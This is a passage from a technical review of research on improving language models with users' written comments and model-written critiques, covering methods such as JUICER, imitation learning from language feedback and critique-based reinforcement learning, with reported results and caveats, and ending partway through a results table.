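The self-feeding chatbot chose its replies from a list. After training on 20,000 examples of ordinary conversation, it picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 30.3 percent of the time. Adding 60,000 answers to its question raised this to 37.8 percent. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the same answers added only about one point. They were still an efficient kind of data, since 20,000 of them helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Hancock and colleagues suggest that this is because each answer addressed a mistake the bot had made. (Comment prediction has returned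 in current reinforcement learning, which the next section but one covers.)

### Turning comments into corrected replies

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, found a better use for the comments in FITS. Their starting point was that users of a deployed chatbot seldom press thumbs up or down (BlenderBot 3's users did so for about 5 to 6 percent of its messages) but may complain in their next message. To imitate this, the researchers kept the labels and corrections for only 20 percent of the training replies, and kept all the comments. Their method, JUICER, has four steps:

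1. Train a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones. Also train a "reply corrector", which reads a conversation, a bad reply and the user's comment, and writes a better reply.
2. Use the classifier to label the remaining 80 percent of replies.
3. Have the corrector write 60 new versions of each bad reply, and keep the one the classifier scores highest.
4. Fine-tune the chatbot on the good replies and the corrected ones.

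Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", contain nothing the corrector can use. JUICER has a filter meant to remove these comments, which kept about 62 percent of the cases.

JUICER raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2 to 41.9 percent, and to 45.5 percent when combined with DIRECTOR. The combined result is close to the 47.0 percent that BlenderBot 2 reached with the full set of labels and module-level feedback. Fine-tuning on the 20 percent of corrections alone produced 39.4 percent, so the rest of the basic version of JUICER, including the comments, added only 2.5 points.

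To isolate the effect of the comments, the researchers measured how closely the bots' wording matched workers' written corrections, on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't use human judges for this. BlenderBot 2 scored 14.4 before training and 16.7 after training with JUICER, or 15.7 if JUICER left out the rewritten replies. Comments helped the corrector, which scored 20.2 when it could read them, but it still scored 18.4 when it couldn't.

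Comment prediction lowered BlenderBot 2's score from 14.4 to 13.1 in this test, but it had only a fifth of the comments to learn from. In the FITS experiment, where it had all of them, it raised the score to 15.5. JUICER did better than comment prediction did in either experiment, but it also had some labels and corrections.

Comments were most useful for detecting bad replies. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over good and bad replies, rose from about 75 to 96 percent when it could read the user's next message. But in FITS, a comment followed every bad reply. On conversations from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3, where users could write anything or change the subject, the classifier's accuracy was only 60 percent with the next message and 57 percent without it. Guessing would score 50 percent. JUICER also assumes that users mean well, and a later section covers some who don't.

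### Fine-tuning on revised answers

JUICER needed a specially trained corrector because its language models were small. When Shi and colleagues simply prompted BlenderBot 2 to correct its replies and trained it on the results, it scored no better than before. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had found a similar limit with GPT-3 in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They asked versions of different sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest, with 175 billion weights, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 percent of the time, and the next largest did so 8.7 percent of the time.

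The researchers used the largest models to develop a method they later called imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A language model summarises a post, and a person comments on the summary.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several revisions.
3. A selection method picks the revision that best reflects the comment.
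4. The researchers fine-tune a model to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

The last step is meant to make the improvement permanent, so that the model writes better summaries of new posts without any comments.

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers wrote 100 comments themselves. The model produced 20 revisions for each, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the comment. This works if a comment describes the ideal summary, but not if it only points out faults. After GPT-3 was fine-tuned, judges preferred its summaries to Reddit users' summaries 51 percent of the time.

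A version fine-tuned on the original summaries, without any feedback, already reached 44 percent. In a direct comparison, judges preferred the version trained on revisions 57 percent of the time, but with only 100 test posts, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on people's preferences.

### Comments compared with preferences

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) added that comparison, using 5,000 posts and experienced annotators. For each post, the same annotator chose the better of two summaries, commented on the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The model used each comment to write five revisions of the third summary. The researchers then asked a language model whether each revision took the comment into account, and kept the one with the highest probability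 of a yes.

To use the preferences, they trained a reward model on the annotators' choices. A language model then generated 64 summaries of each new post, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-64 sampling). The table shows how often judges preferred each method's summaries to those written by the annotators, counting a tie as half a win. The times are averages from a smaller set of posts.

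| Feedback | Annotator's time per post | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 182.5 seconds | 36.0% |
| Written summary | 195.5 seconds | 35.4% |
| Choice between two, with best-of-64 sampling | 61.5 seconds | 45.1% |
| Comment and choice, with best-of-64 sampling | 244 seconds | 50.8% |

Training on preferences beat training on comments by nine points, and each preference took annotators about a third as long to give as a comment. In the roughly 250 hours needed for 5,000 comments, they could have given nearly 15,000 preferences. More preferences would probably have helped, since the reward model's accuracy at predicting them rose from 67 to 73 percent as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 5,000.

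However, the advantage of best-of-64 sampling doesn't come from the type of feedback alone. The preference method generated 64 summaries and kept one, while the model trained on comments generated only one. The two methods also used different versions of GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for the version that generated the 64 summaries.

Comparing the two methods that used best-of-64 sampling with the same reward model is a fairer way to measure the effect of comments. Starting from the model trained on comments added 5.7 points, but fine-tuning might have helped even without comments. In a separate evaluation, summaries from the version of GPT-3 that wrote the originals beat human-written summaries 22.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on those original summaries raised the rate to 27.3 percent. Fine-tuning on the revisions raised it to 31.3 percent, so the revisions added about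 four points.

Some of those four points might not have depended on people's comments either. When the researchers told the model to improve its summaries without giving it a comment, judges preferred the revision to the original 59 percent of the time. That rose to 64 percent with a comment, and to 69 percent with a comment and a choice of five revisions. The comments did affect what the model fixed, since the selected revisions dealt with the annotator's main point 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for revisions written without the comment. The researchers' comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on revisions written without comments, which would have shown how much the annotators contributed.

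Commenting on a summary took almost as long as writing one from scratch and led to about the same result. The summaries were only a sentence or two long, so commenting could save little time. It should save more on long outputs, where a person can describe a fault in a sentence but would need an hour to produce the whole output.

### Learning a reward from comments

Comments can also train a reward model. The rest of the training can then stay the same, which makes comments easier to compare with preferences. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested this with 26 people. A simulated agent crossed a grid of 50 squares in ten steps and had to learn a path that only the participants could see. Household objects on the grid served as landmarks.

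All participants wrote comments, such as "Go above the clock". GPT-4o turned each comment into good or bad labels for particular squares, and the system used the labels to update its estimate of the reward and plan a new path. In separate runs, some of the same people chose the better of two paths, and the system had to give the same credit or blame to every square where the paths differed. Each run lasted four rounds.

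Comments worked significantly better than choices only when the researchers told participants how to phrase them (p = 0.0024, where p is the probability of seeing at least this large a difference by chance). Without instructions, there was no significant difference (p = 0.55). Participants often mentioned things the agent had no information about, for example "follow the gray path until you reach the star". The instructions told them not to refer to the path, the star or earlier attempts, and to identify squares by step number or nearby landmark.

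When participants received instructions, their comments stayed about 17 words long but became much more useful. The agent found the exact path in 25.5 percent of these runs, and in none of the runs with choices or with comments written without instructions. The p-values somewhat overstate the certainty of this result, because the test treated all runs as independent even though each participant completed several.

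In another condition, participants wrote only an overall judgment of the path, such as "it is horrible". The system converted this into a sentiment score and applied it to every square. The results were significantly worse than with choices, which supports the earlier point that text loses its advantage if the system reduces it to a single number.

The researchers also had other language models interpret the same comments. With instructions, the agent's average error after four rounds was 4.7 steps using GPT-3.5 and 2.3 using Sonar-reasoning, a newer model. Without instructions, the error was 6.7 steps using GPT-3.5 and 4.5 using Sonar-reasoning. The newer model therefore made up for unclear writing about as well as the instructions did, and today's models are stronger still. The experiment did not report how long each round of feedback took, so it doesn't show which method makes better use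 of people's time.

Comments also did much better than choices in tests with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, but one of the authors wrote all the comments. In the main cube test, the agent had to make an orange X on the front face, and all ten comments stated this goal outright, which is more than a choice between two videos could convey. But a user who can describe the goal that precisely could put it in the original request, before the model makes any mistakes.

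### When a comment is quicker than a choice

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, found that typing a comment took less time than making a choice in one task. Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove, once by choosing between pairs of movements and once by watching single movements and typing short comments such as "move farther from the stove".

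The researchers had already trained a model to represent movements and phrases as vectors, or lists of numbers. Adding the vector for "move faster" to a movement's vector gives the vector for an imaginary, faster version. When a user comments on a movement, the system builds the improved version this way and assumes that the user would prefer it to the one they saw. It then fits a reward model to these assumed preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section.

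The system also draws a second conclusion from each comment. The user could have asked for any change, so the one they asked for probably matters more to them than the ones they didn't mention. In simulations, the reward model learned best when it used both conclusions. A choice between two movements doesn't support the second conclusion, because the user doesn't pick what to talk about.

Participants took 11.3 percent less time per comment than per choice, including typing time. They watched one movement before commenting and two before choosing. They also rated the movements that the robot learned from comments significantly higher overall. Nine of the ten participants considered comments time-efficient, and only one said the same of choices. But eight found choices convenient, compared with six for comments.

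Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took three times as long to write a comment as to make a choice. They had to read a post and work out what was most wrong with its summary, whereas the robot's users could say in a few words how they wanted to change its speed or its distance from the pan. Comments are therefore most likely to save time when an output is slow to inspect and its fault is easy to name. The robot could interpret comments only about objects in its training data, so if someone had put a glass next to the pan, telling the robot to avoid it might have had no useful effect.

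## Tests that give a model the user's words and ask it to revise

Testing a comment without changing the model's weights is a more direct way to measure how much it helps. The model writes two revisions of a faulty answer, one with the user's comment and one without it. Any difference between them should come from the comment, since no training method can affect the result. Someone still has to decide which revision is better, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

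### Comments taken from chat logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, people were mostly testing chatbots against each other. In WildChat, they used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. From each collection, the researchers took 1,000 cases in which the user's next message was negative feedback, such as a complaint, a correction or a rephrased request. (A later section covers how common such messages are.)

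The original chatbots did not always use the feedback well. In LMSYS, a reward model given the user's comment rated the chatbot's next answer higher than its first only 58 percent of the time. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the figure was 74 percent.

The researchers then had a better model, GPT-4o-mini, answer each request twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the user's comment as well. In LMSYS, the reward model preferred the version written with the comment in 48 percent of cases when its input included the comment, but in only 19 percent when it didn't. The WildChat results were similar.

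The 19 percent is not surprising. If the purchasing manager's comment shows that "late in March" refers to the delivery date, a judge that sees only the original question has no reason to prefer an answer based on that date. The 48 percent counts more against the comments, but the comparison was uneven because the version with the comment was also given a weaker model's faulty answer and may have copied some of its flaws.

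Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the new answers. Training on answers written with the users' comments gave better results than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people. It gave worse results in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. In the worst case, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. They conclude that users' comments are a noisy training signal.

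### Planting faults in good answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the comments are useful but that the usual evaluation does not show this. They introduced the faults themselves so that they would know for certain what was wrong with each answer.

The test began with 500 difficult requests, mainly about software and mathematics, and the answers OpenAI's o3 gave to them. Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged copies of each answer. One swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic. For example, a database command to delete inactive users might lose its condition and delete every user. People checked 64 of the damaged copies and judged 92 percent of them clearly wrong.

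Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short messages about each fault, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. The first gave the fix ("You forgot to import json"), the second pointed to the problem ("Seems like a step is missing"), and the third said only that something was wrong ("Broken"). Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each fault was gone. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

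The table shows how many faults each model repaired. The "Recovered" columns cover only the faults a model missed without feedback and show what share of them it repaired with each message.

| Message | Larger model: repaired | Recovered | Smaller model: repaired | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 49.2% | – |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 25% | 59.5% | 20% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 47% | 65.9% | 33% |
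| How to fix it | 95.6% | 68% | 80.8% | 62% |

Telling either model only "wrong" provided roughly a third of the benefit of giving it the full fix. Naming the problem provided 70 percent of that benefit for the larger model but only 53 percent for the smaller one, which more often needed to be told what to do. A capable model can therefore work with less detailed comments, although even the larger one left almost a third of its missed faults unrepaired when given the fix.

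The one-bit message may look weak partly because the prompt already asked the models to identify gaps and inaccuracies, even without feedback, so "wrong" only confirmed that there was something to find. The larger model's result is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers tested the two vaguer messages on only 400 of the 2,000 answers, and an appendix gives lower figures, with the repair rate rising only from 81.7 to 84.9 percent after a bare "wrong". For swapped causes and effects, the repair rate fell from 84.8 to 79.6 percent after that message.

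The experiment shows how much a correct and relevant message can help, but real users sometimes complain about the wrong thing. The larger model also had to repair faults it had introduced, which may have made them easier for it to find.

### Repairs in real conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations. They first had a model discard about half of the comments because they reflected one person's taste or situation, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. With the remaining comments, the larger model's repair rate rose from 70 to 89 percent and the smaller model's from 26 to 53 percent.

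These figures are much weaker evidence than those for planted faults. Nobody knew for certain what was wrong with the original answers, so "repaired" means only that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that the revision addressed the comment. A model that has read a comment can address it more easily than one that hasn't, even if the comment is mistaken. Human annotators agreed poorly with these verdicts in this part of the study (kappa 0.24).

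### Why an LLM judge can miss a repair

In the next test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of two revisions, one written with the comment and one without. It saw the question but not the comment. When the larger model had revised answers with planted faults, Gemini chose the revision written without the comment 38 percent of the time and the one written with it 27 percent of the time. The rest were ties. Yet the revisions written with the comment had repaired more faults.

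The judge could reasonably prefer the revision made without feedback if both revisions fixed the fault. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed it and the other did not. The table shows how often the judge chose the repaired answer.

| Source of the fault | Larger model's revisions | Smaller model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 54.6% (205 cases) | 80.8% (574 cases) |
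| Real conversations | 34% (215 cases) | 54% (274 cases) |

When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the planted fault, the judge chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. But two revisions also differ in wording and layout, which makes a small factual error easy to overlook. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to favour.

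The judge may also have missed the same faults as the model that wrote the revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's work, it chose the repaired answer 87.7 percent of the time if it could have fixed the fault itself, but 72.2 percent of the time if it had needed feedback. So when a comment gives a model information it couldn't work out, a similar model is more likely to miss the benefit.

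The 54.6 percent figure is more reliable evidence of this problem than the 34 percent figure, which relies on verdicts about real comments. Human annotators often disagreed with those verdicts, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices. The problem also varies between models. In a preliminary test with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the repaired answer 95 percent of the time.

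This reply accounts well for the 19 percent that Liu and colleagues found when their reward model wasn't shown the comment, but less well for the 48 percent they found when it was, or for the lower WildBench scores, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. It still gives researchers a good reason to show the judge the user's comment, or to have the judge check for the particular fault rather than choose the better answer overall.

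### Good feedback that models don't use

Even a correct comment may not lead to a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback and up to ten attempts to use it. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, had the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, and it explained what was wrong with each attempt. A filter removed the final answer from any explanation that gave it away.

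The explanations helped far more than the message "The answer is wrong!" With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47 percent when told only that it was wrong. On difficult science questions, the figures were 96.5 and 86 percent. But every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts.

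The researchers then examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still hadn't solved. Depending on the task and whether the model used extended reasoning, they attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures to the model not acting on clear, accurate feedback. Poor feedback explained most of the others.

Some of this behaviour is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, models kept returning to the same one or two options after being told that these were wrong. Eliminating each rejected option would solve any four-option question by the fourth attempt, even if the feedback only marked answers right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent repeats by generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those the model had already given. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

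The researchers found no explanation for the problem. It was not related to how confident the model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the reasoning needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. What they call "feedback resistance" may also include cases where the model accepted the advice but couldn't carry it out. For example, no model got more than 20 percent right on a task that required multiplying long numbers by unfamiliar rules.

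Models can do much better if the feedback states exactly what is missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Claude Opus 4.1 met every requirement on 18.7 percent of problems at first. After four rounds of feedback on which requirements it had missed, it met them all on 98.4 percent. Without that feedback, it reached 20.8 percent, and no model got above 31.3 percent.

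Much of the difference between the two studies probably arises because checklist items can come close to supplying the answer, which Jiang and colleagues deliberately withheld. GPT-5 improved less than Claude Opus 4.1 with the same kind of feedback, starting higher, at 27.5 percent, but reaching only 79.0 percent. Models given only half of the checklist fixed most of the items they were given and continued to miss the items they weren't given. A user who lists two of four problems will therefore probably have to mention the other two later.

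### What the critic has to know

In *Seq@K*, the most recent of these studies, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of getting a written critique from the effect of what the critic knows. They gave five models 30 tasks each that required applying specialised instructions. They then counted the requirements that each model failed on its first attempt but met in its best later attempt.

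| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

A written critique from an uninformed critic was no better than a yes/no verdict, and neither was better than starting again. The informed critic doubled the number of repairs. This supports the theoretical point that feedback helps because of its content, not because it is in words. Users are usually well informed about whether an answer fits what they meant. The manager, for example, knows which date matters, but may know no more than the assistant about why a query runs slowly.

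Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can be enough if the model can find the fault itself. On programming tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with the same number of independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same message made a difference of at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48 percent of its revisions.

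Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It judged that 44 percent addressed all of the feedback, 34 percent addressed some of it and 22 percent addressed none. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing a side-job adviser with instructions to decline other topics. It received feedback that it had answered an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, but it still answered the question in every later attempt and changed only the side job it recommended.

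Some revisions addressed all the feedback but broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met. A user who checks only the part they complained about could miss the new fault.

A model's skill at using feedback is hard to predict from its other results, so developers who want that skill have to test for it directly. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the improvement from feedback had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the improvement from making more attempts without feedback.

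### Keeping a wrong answer and giving up a right one

Earlier answers in a conversation can keep a model from revising correctly. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving new clues. When a clue ruled out their previous answer, 14 open-weight models repeated it 29 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the model, and four frontier models did so 15 to 29 percent of the time. A general instruction to ignore earlier answers did not help one of the open models, whose accuracy fell from 58.0 to 54.7 percent.

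Models can also give in too easily when a user challenges them. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the GPT model abandoned a correct response to an unanswerable question in 10 to 14 percent of cases. On answerable questions, the Claude model kept its wrong answer 57 to 59 percent of the time and often gave a different wrong answer the rest of the time. Making a model more willing to change its mind would therefore not be enough, because it also has to recognise when the user is mistaken.

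In a long conversation, the model may first have to identify which of its assumptions the user objects to. If a manager rejects a list of suppliers, the cause could be a misunderstanding from several messages earlier. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method that estimates which earlier interpretation ruled out what the user wanted, then checks or discards it. In simulated conversations, the method needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative tested.

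### Storing comments for later questions

Each of these repairs applies to only one answer, but the manager would also like the assistant to use the delivery date next month. On questions about words, GPT-3 understood what it was being asked 37 percent of the time without MemPrompt, the store of users' clarifications described in the first section, and 98 percent of the time with it. Filling the prompt with the most recent clarifications, relevant or not, achieved 80 percent at about three times the cost.

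Madaan and colleagues also tested both constrained and free-form feedback on questions about whether an action is ethical. When GPT-3 misunderstood a situation, the simulated user either named the right category, such as "harm", or stated the relevant principle in words. Categories raised accuracy from 48.3 to 60.0 percent, and written principles raised it from 34.4 to 45.2 percent. The gains were similar, but they chose especially long situations for the written feedback, so the figures don't show which kind works better.

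Finding the right comment was harder for these questions than for word puzzles. For example, submitting a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions share hardly any words. Accuracy on the questions with written feedback was 38.5 percent with an ordinary search method, compared with 45.2 percent with a model trained to guess what kind of comment would be relevant. The researchers note that a memory shared between users could contain contradictory, malicious or private comments.

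Sometimes the system finds a stored comment that it should ignore. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, dealt with this by having developers write each correction as a condition and a consequence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of their system, the gate, estimates the probability g that the condition is true of a new text. Another part makes a prediction that takes the consequence into account. The system then combines this with the original prediction:

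final prediction = g × (prediction with the patch) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20 percent chance of being positive, and the patch raises this to 95 percent. If the gate is 90 percent sure that the patch applies (g = 0.9), the final probability is 87.5 percent. For a news report about a real bomb in a restaurant, g should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

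In controlled tests with patches that specified the right label, the system applied them correctly every time and never changed a prediction that it should have left alone. When the researchers simply pasted the patches into the model's input, it got 69 percent of the relevant cases right and changed 36 percent of the predictions that should have stayed the same. (A later section covers comments that models apply too broadly after training.)

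Murty and colleagues also make a rare direct comparison between written corrections and labels. Fine-tuning needed up to 100 labelled examples to match the improvement from one to seven patches, and it sometimes introduced new errors. Writing the patches took some effort, because the researchers first read 10 to 20 of the model's mistakes to decide what to write. The patches were also general rules written by experts, while a user's comment is often about a single answer.

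Today's models follow instructions in their prompts much better than the small model in that experiment did, and current assistants mostly rely on this ability to use stored notes. But they still have to decide when a note applies. A note that the manager "means the delivery date" should change the answer to a question about late suppliers, but not to one about how many orders the company placed in March.

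*MemoryBench* (2025) tested whether memory systems could learn from simulated users' feedback across several languages and types of task. It concluded that the systems were "far from perfect" at using this feedback effectively and efficiently. The bank-service experiment in the first section had better results, but its agent faced the same tasks repeatedly. Neither study shows how well an assistant can apply a real person's comment to a new question weeks later.

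Shortening the record can also remove necessary details. When Yen and colleagues replaced a model's earlier attempts with a summary, its success rate fell by 14.4 points on medical questions and 7.2 points on research reports, but hardly changed on programming tasks. Their test covered only a few attempts at one problem, while an assistant may summarise its notes many times over several months.

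## Models trained on critiques written by other models

Training on comments requires many of them, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Most recent experiments therefore use simulated feedback, in which a second model criticises each answer. Researchers usually compare this feedback with correctness labels from an automatic check of the final answer, which also doesn't require a user.

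### Why a right/wrong reward teaches slowly

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common form of reinforcement learning and the usual point of comparison. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group,

often divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, point out that these are the problems where extra supervision would be most useful.

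Groups in which every attempt is wrong are common early in training. If a model succeeds on a fraction q of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − q)⁸. This probability is 62 percent for a model that solves 5.8 percent of problems, and 99 percent for one that solves 0.1 percent. The share of all-wrong groups is even higher if some problems are harder than others.

Even when a group contains both correct and failed attempts, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so training also makes the correct steps in a failed attempt less likely.

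### Learning to do without the critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used critiques to get more out of failed attempts. Their learner was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and their critic was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion. The training repeats four steps:

1. The learner attempts a problem.
2. The critic reads the attempt, without a reference answer, and writes up to 200 words about its mistakes. The critique ends by stating whether the attempt was correct.
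3. The learner reads the critique and tries again.
4. Training makes good second tries more likely as responses to the original problem, without a critique in the prompt.

The last step is self-distillation. Users want a good answer the first time, so the learner has to improve when no critique is available.

An obvious way to carry out step 4 is to compare each second try with the average of the group's second tries. But if the critiques are good, the second tries may all succeed, and then their advantages are all zero. For a second-try success rate p and N attempts, all succeed with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

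chance of no update = p^N + (1 − p)^N.

If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all eight succeed is 17 percent for p = 0.8, 66 percent for p = 0.95 and 92 percent for p = 0.99. Beyond a certain point, the learner would learn less from better critiques, even if its first tries were still failing.

Song and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the first tries instead. If one of eight first tries was right and all eight second tries are, each second try gets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The update is now zero only if every attempt is right both times, leaving nothing to learn, or wrong both times, meaning the critiques didn't help. This change considerably improved the results in their tests on logic puzzles and mathematics.

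Another problem is that the learner wrote its second tries after reading a critique, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without one. In theory, one can correct for this by weighting each second try by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, so a few answers would have dominated the training. Song and colleagues left the weights out, which biases the training but was more stable and worked better.

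They also tried fine-tuning on only the correct second tries, much like the method Scheurer and colleagues had used for summaries. This did worse, probably because the model learned nothing from the second tries that failed.

### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues' other method replaces step 4 with critique prediction. The learner is trained to generate the critic's feedback on its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. The 2022 chatbot experiments also used critique prediction, with modest results.

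Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques improves a model's answers because successes are too rare to learn from efficiently. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the right update, or about 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1 percent. Critiques also contain usable information about failures. For a simplified model, the researchers prove that critique prediction changes parts of the learner's internal representation that the reward barely affects, but they don't prove that these changes improve its answers.

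A model trained this way can also criticise its own work after deployment. Repeated self-criticism raised accuracy further on the two tasks tested, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

Training a model to predict critiques seems to work only if a reward is used as well. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights only to write critiques, using brief comments from a small model. Its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0 to 9.1 percent.

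### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

The table shows how well Song and colleagues' learner did on its first try, without a critique. In the "Critiques shown" column, the learner saw critiques during training and was rewarded for both tries, but had no special method for learning from their text. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems. The last two rows show scores out of 10 from an LLM judge.

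| Task | Before training | Reward only | Critiques shown | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
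| AIME 2024 (trained on DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (trained on DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On Knights and Knaves puzzles, which require working out which of five people always lie, the two text methods beat reward alone by 43 and 51 points. On MATH500, after training on DAPO, the gains are only 2 and 4 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the largest gain is about one question. Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains to similarity between the training and test problems. For example, one program generated all the Knights and Knaves puzzles, including the 200 in the test.

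Showing the learner critiques during training usually wasn't enough to make it answer well on its first try. On Knights and Knaves, it got 63.6 percent right on its second try but only 35.2 percent on its first, so it had learned to use critiques but not to do as well without them. On Binary Matrix, however, just showing critiques during training raised first-try accuracy from 12.5 to 95.0 percent, and the special methods added less than three points. The paper doesn't discuss this exception.

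To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". With self-distillation, this gave clearly worse results on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. The one exception was first-try accuracy on Knights and Knaves without self-distillation, where full critiques did no better than the correctness labels, presumably because neither had much effect on the first try.

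The content of the critiques may have come largely from the critic's greater ability. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the learner wrongly said that there was no route. The critique listed every square on the correct route, so the learner only had to turn the list into directions. In another example, the critic redid a faulty addition and supplied the right total. These critiques are close to corrections, and they come from a model about 30 times as large as the learner. Song and colleagues didn't train a learner on the critic's solutions for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on feedback about the learner's mistakes.

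### Adding one revision to the group

Critique-GRPO uses revisions more sparingly. Zhang and colleagues built it on their finding that critiques could help a model solve problems it had never solved on its own. The model makes seven attempts at a problem. If all of them fail, it uses critiques to revise them, and the method adds one revision, preferably a correct one, to the original seven. GRPO then trains the model on all eight, so one correct revision is enough to make the advantages nonzero. The method also gives extra weight to words in the revision that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to produce.

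The table shows average accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The reward-only figures are for the better of two versions of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Reward only | 42.7% | 64.5% |
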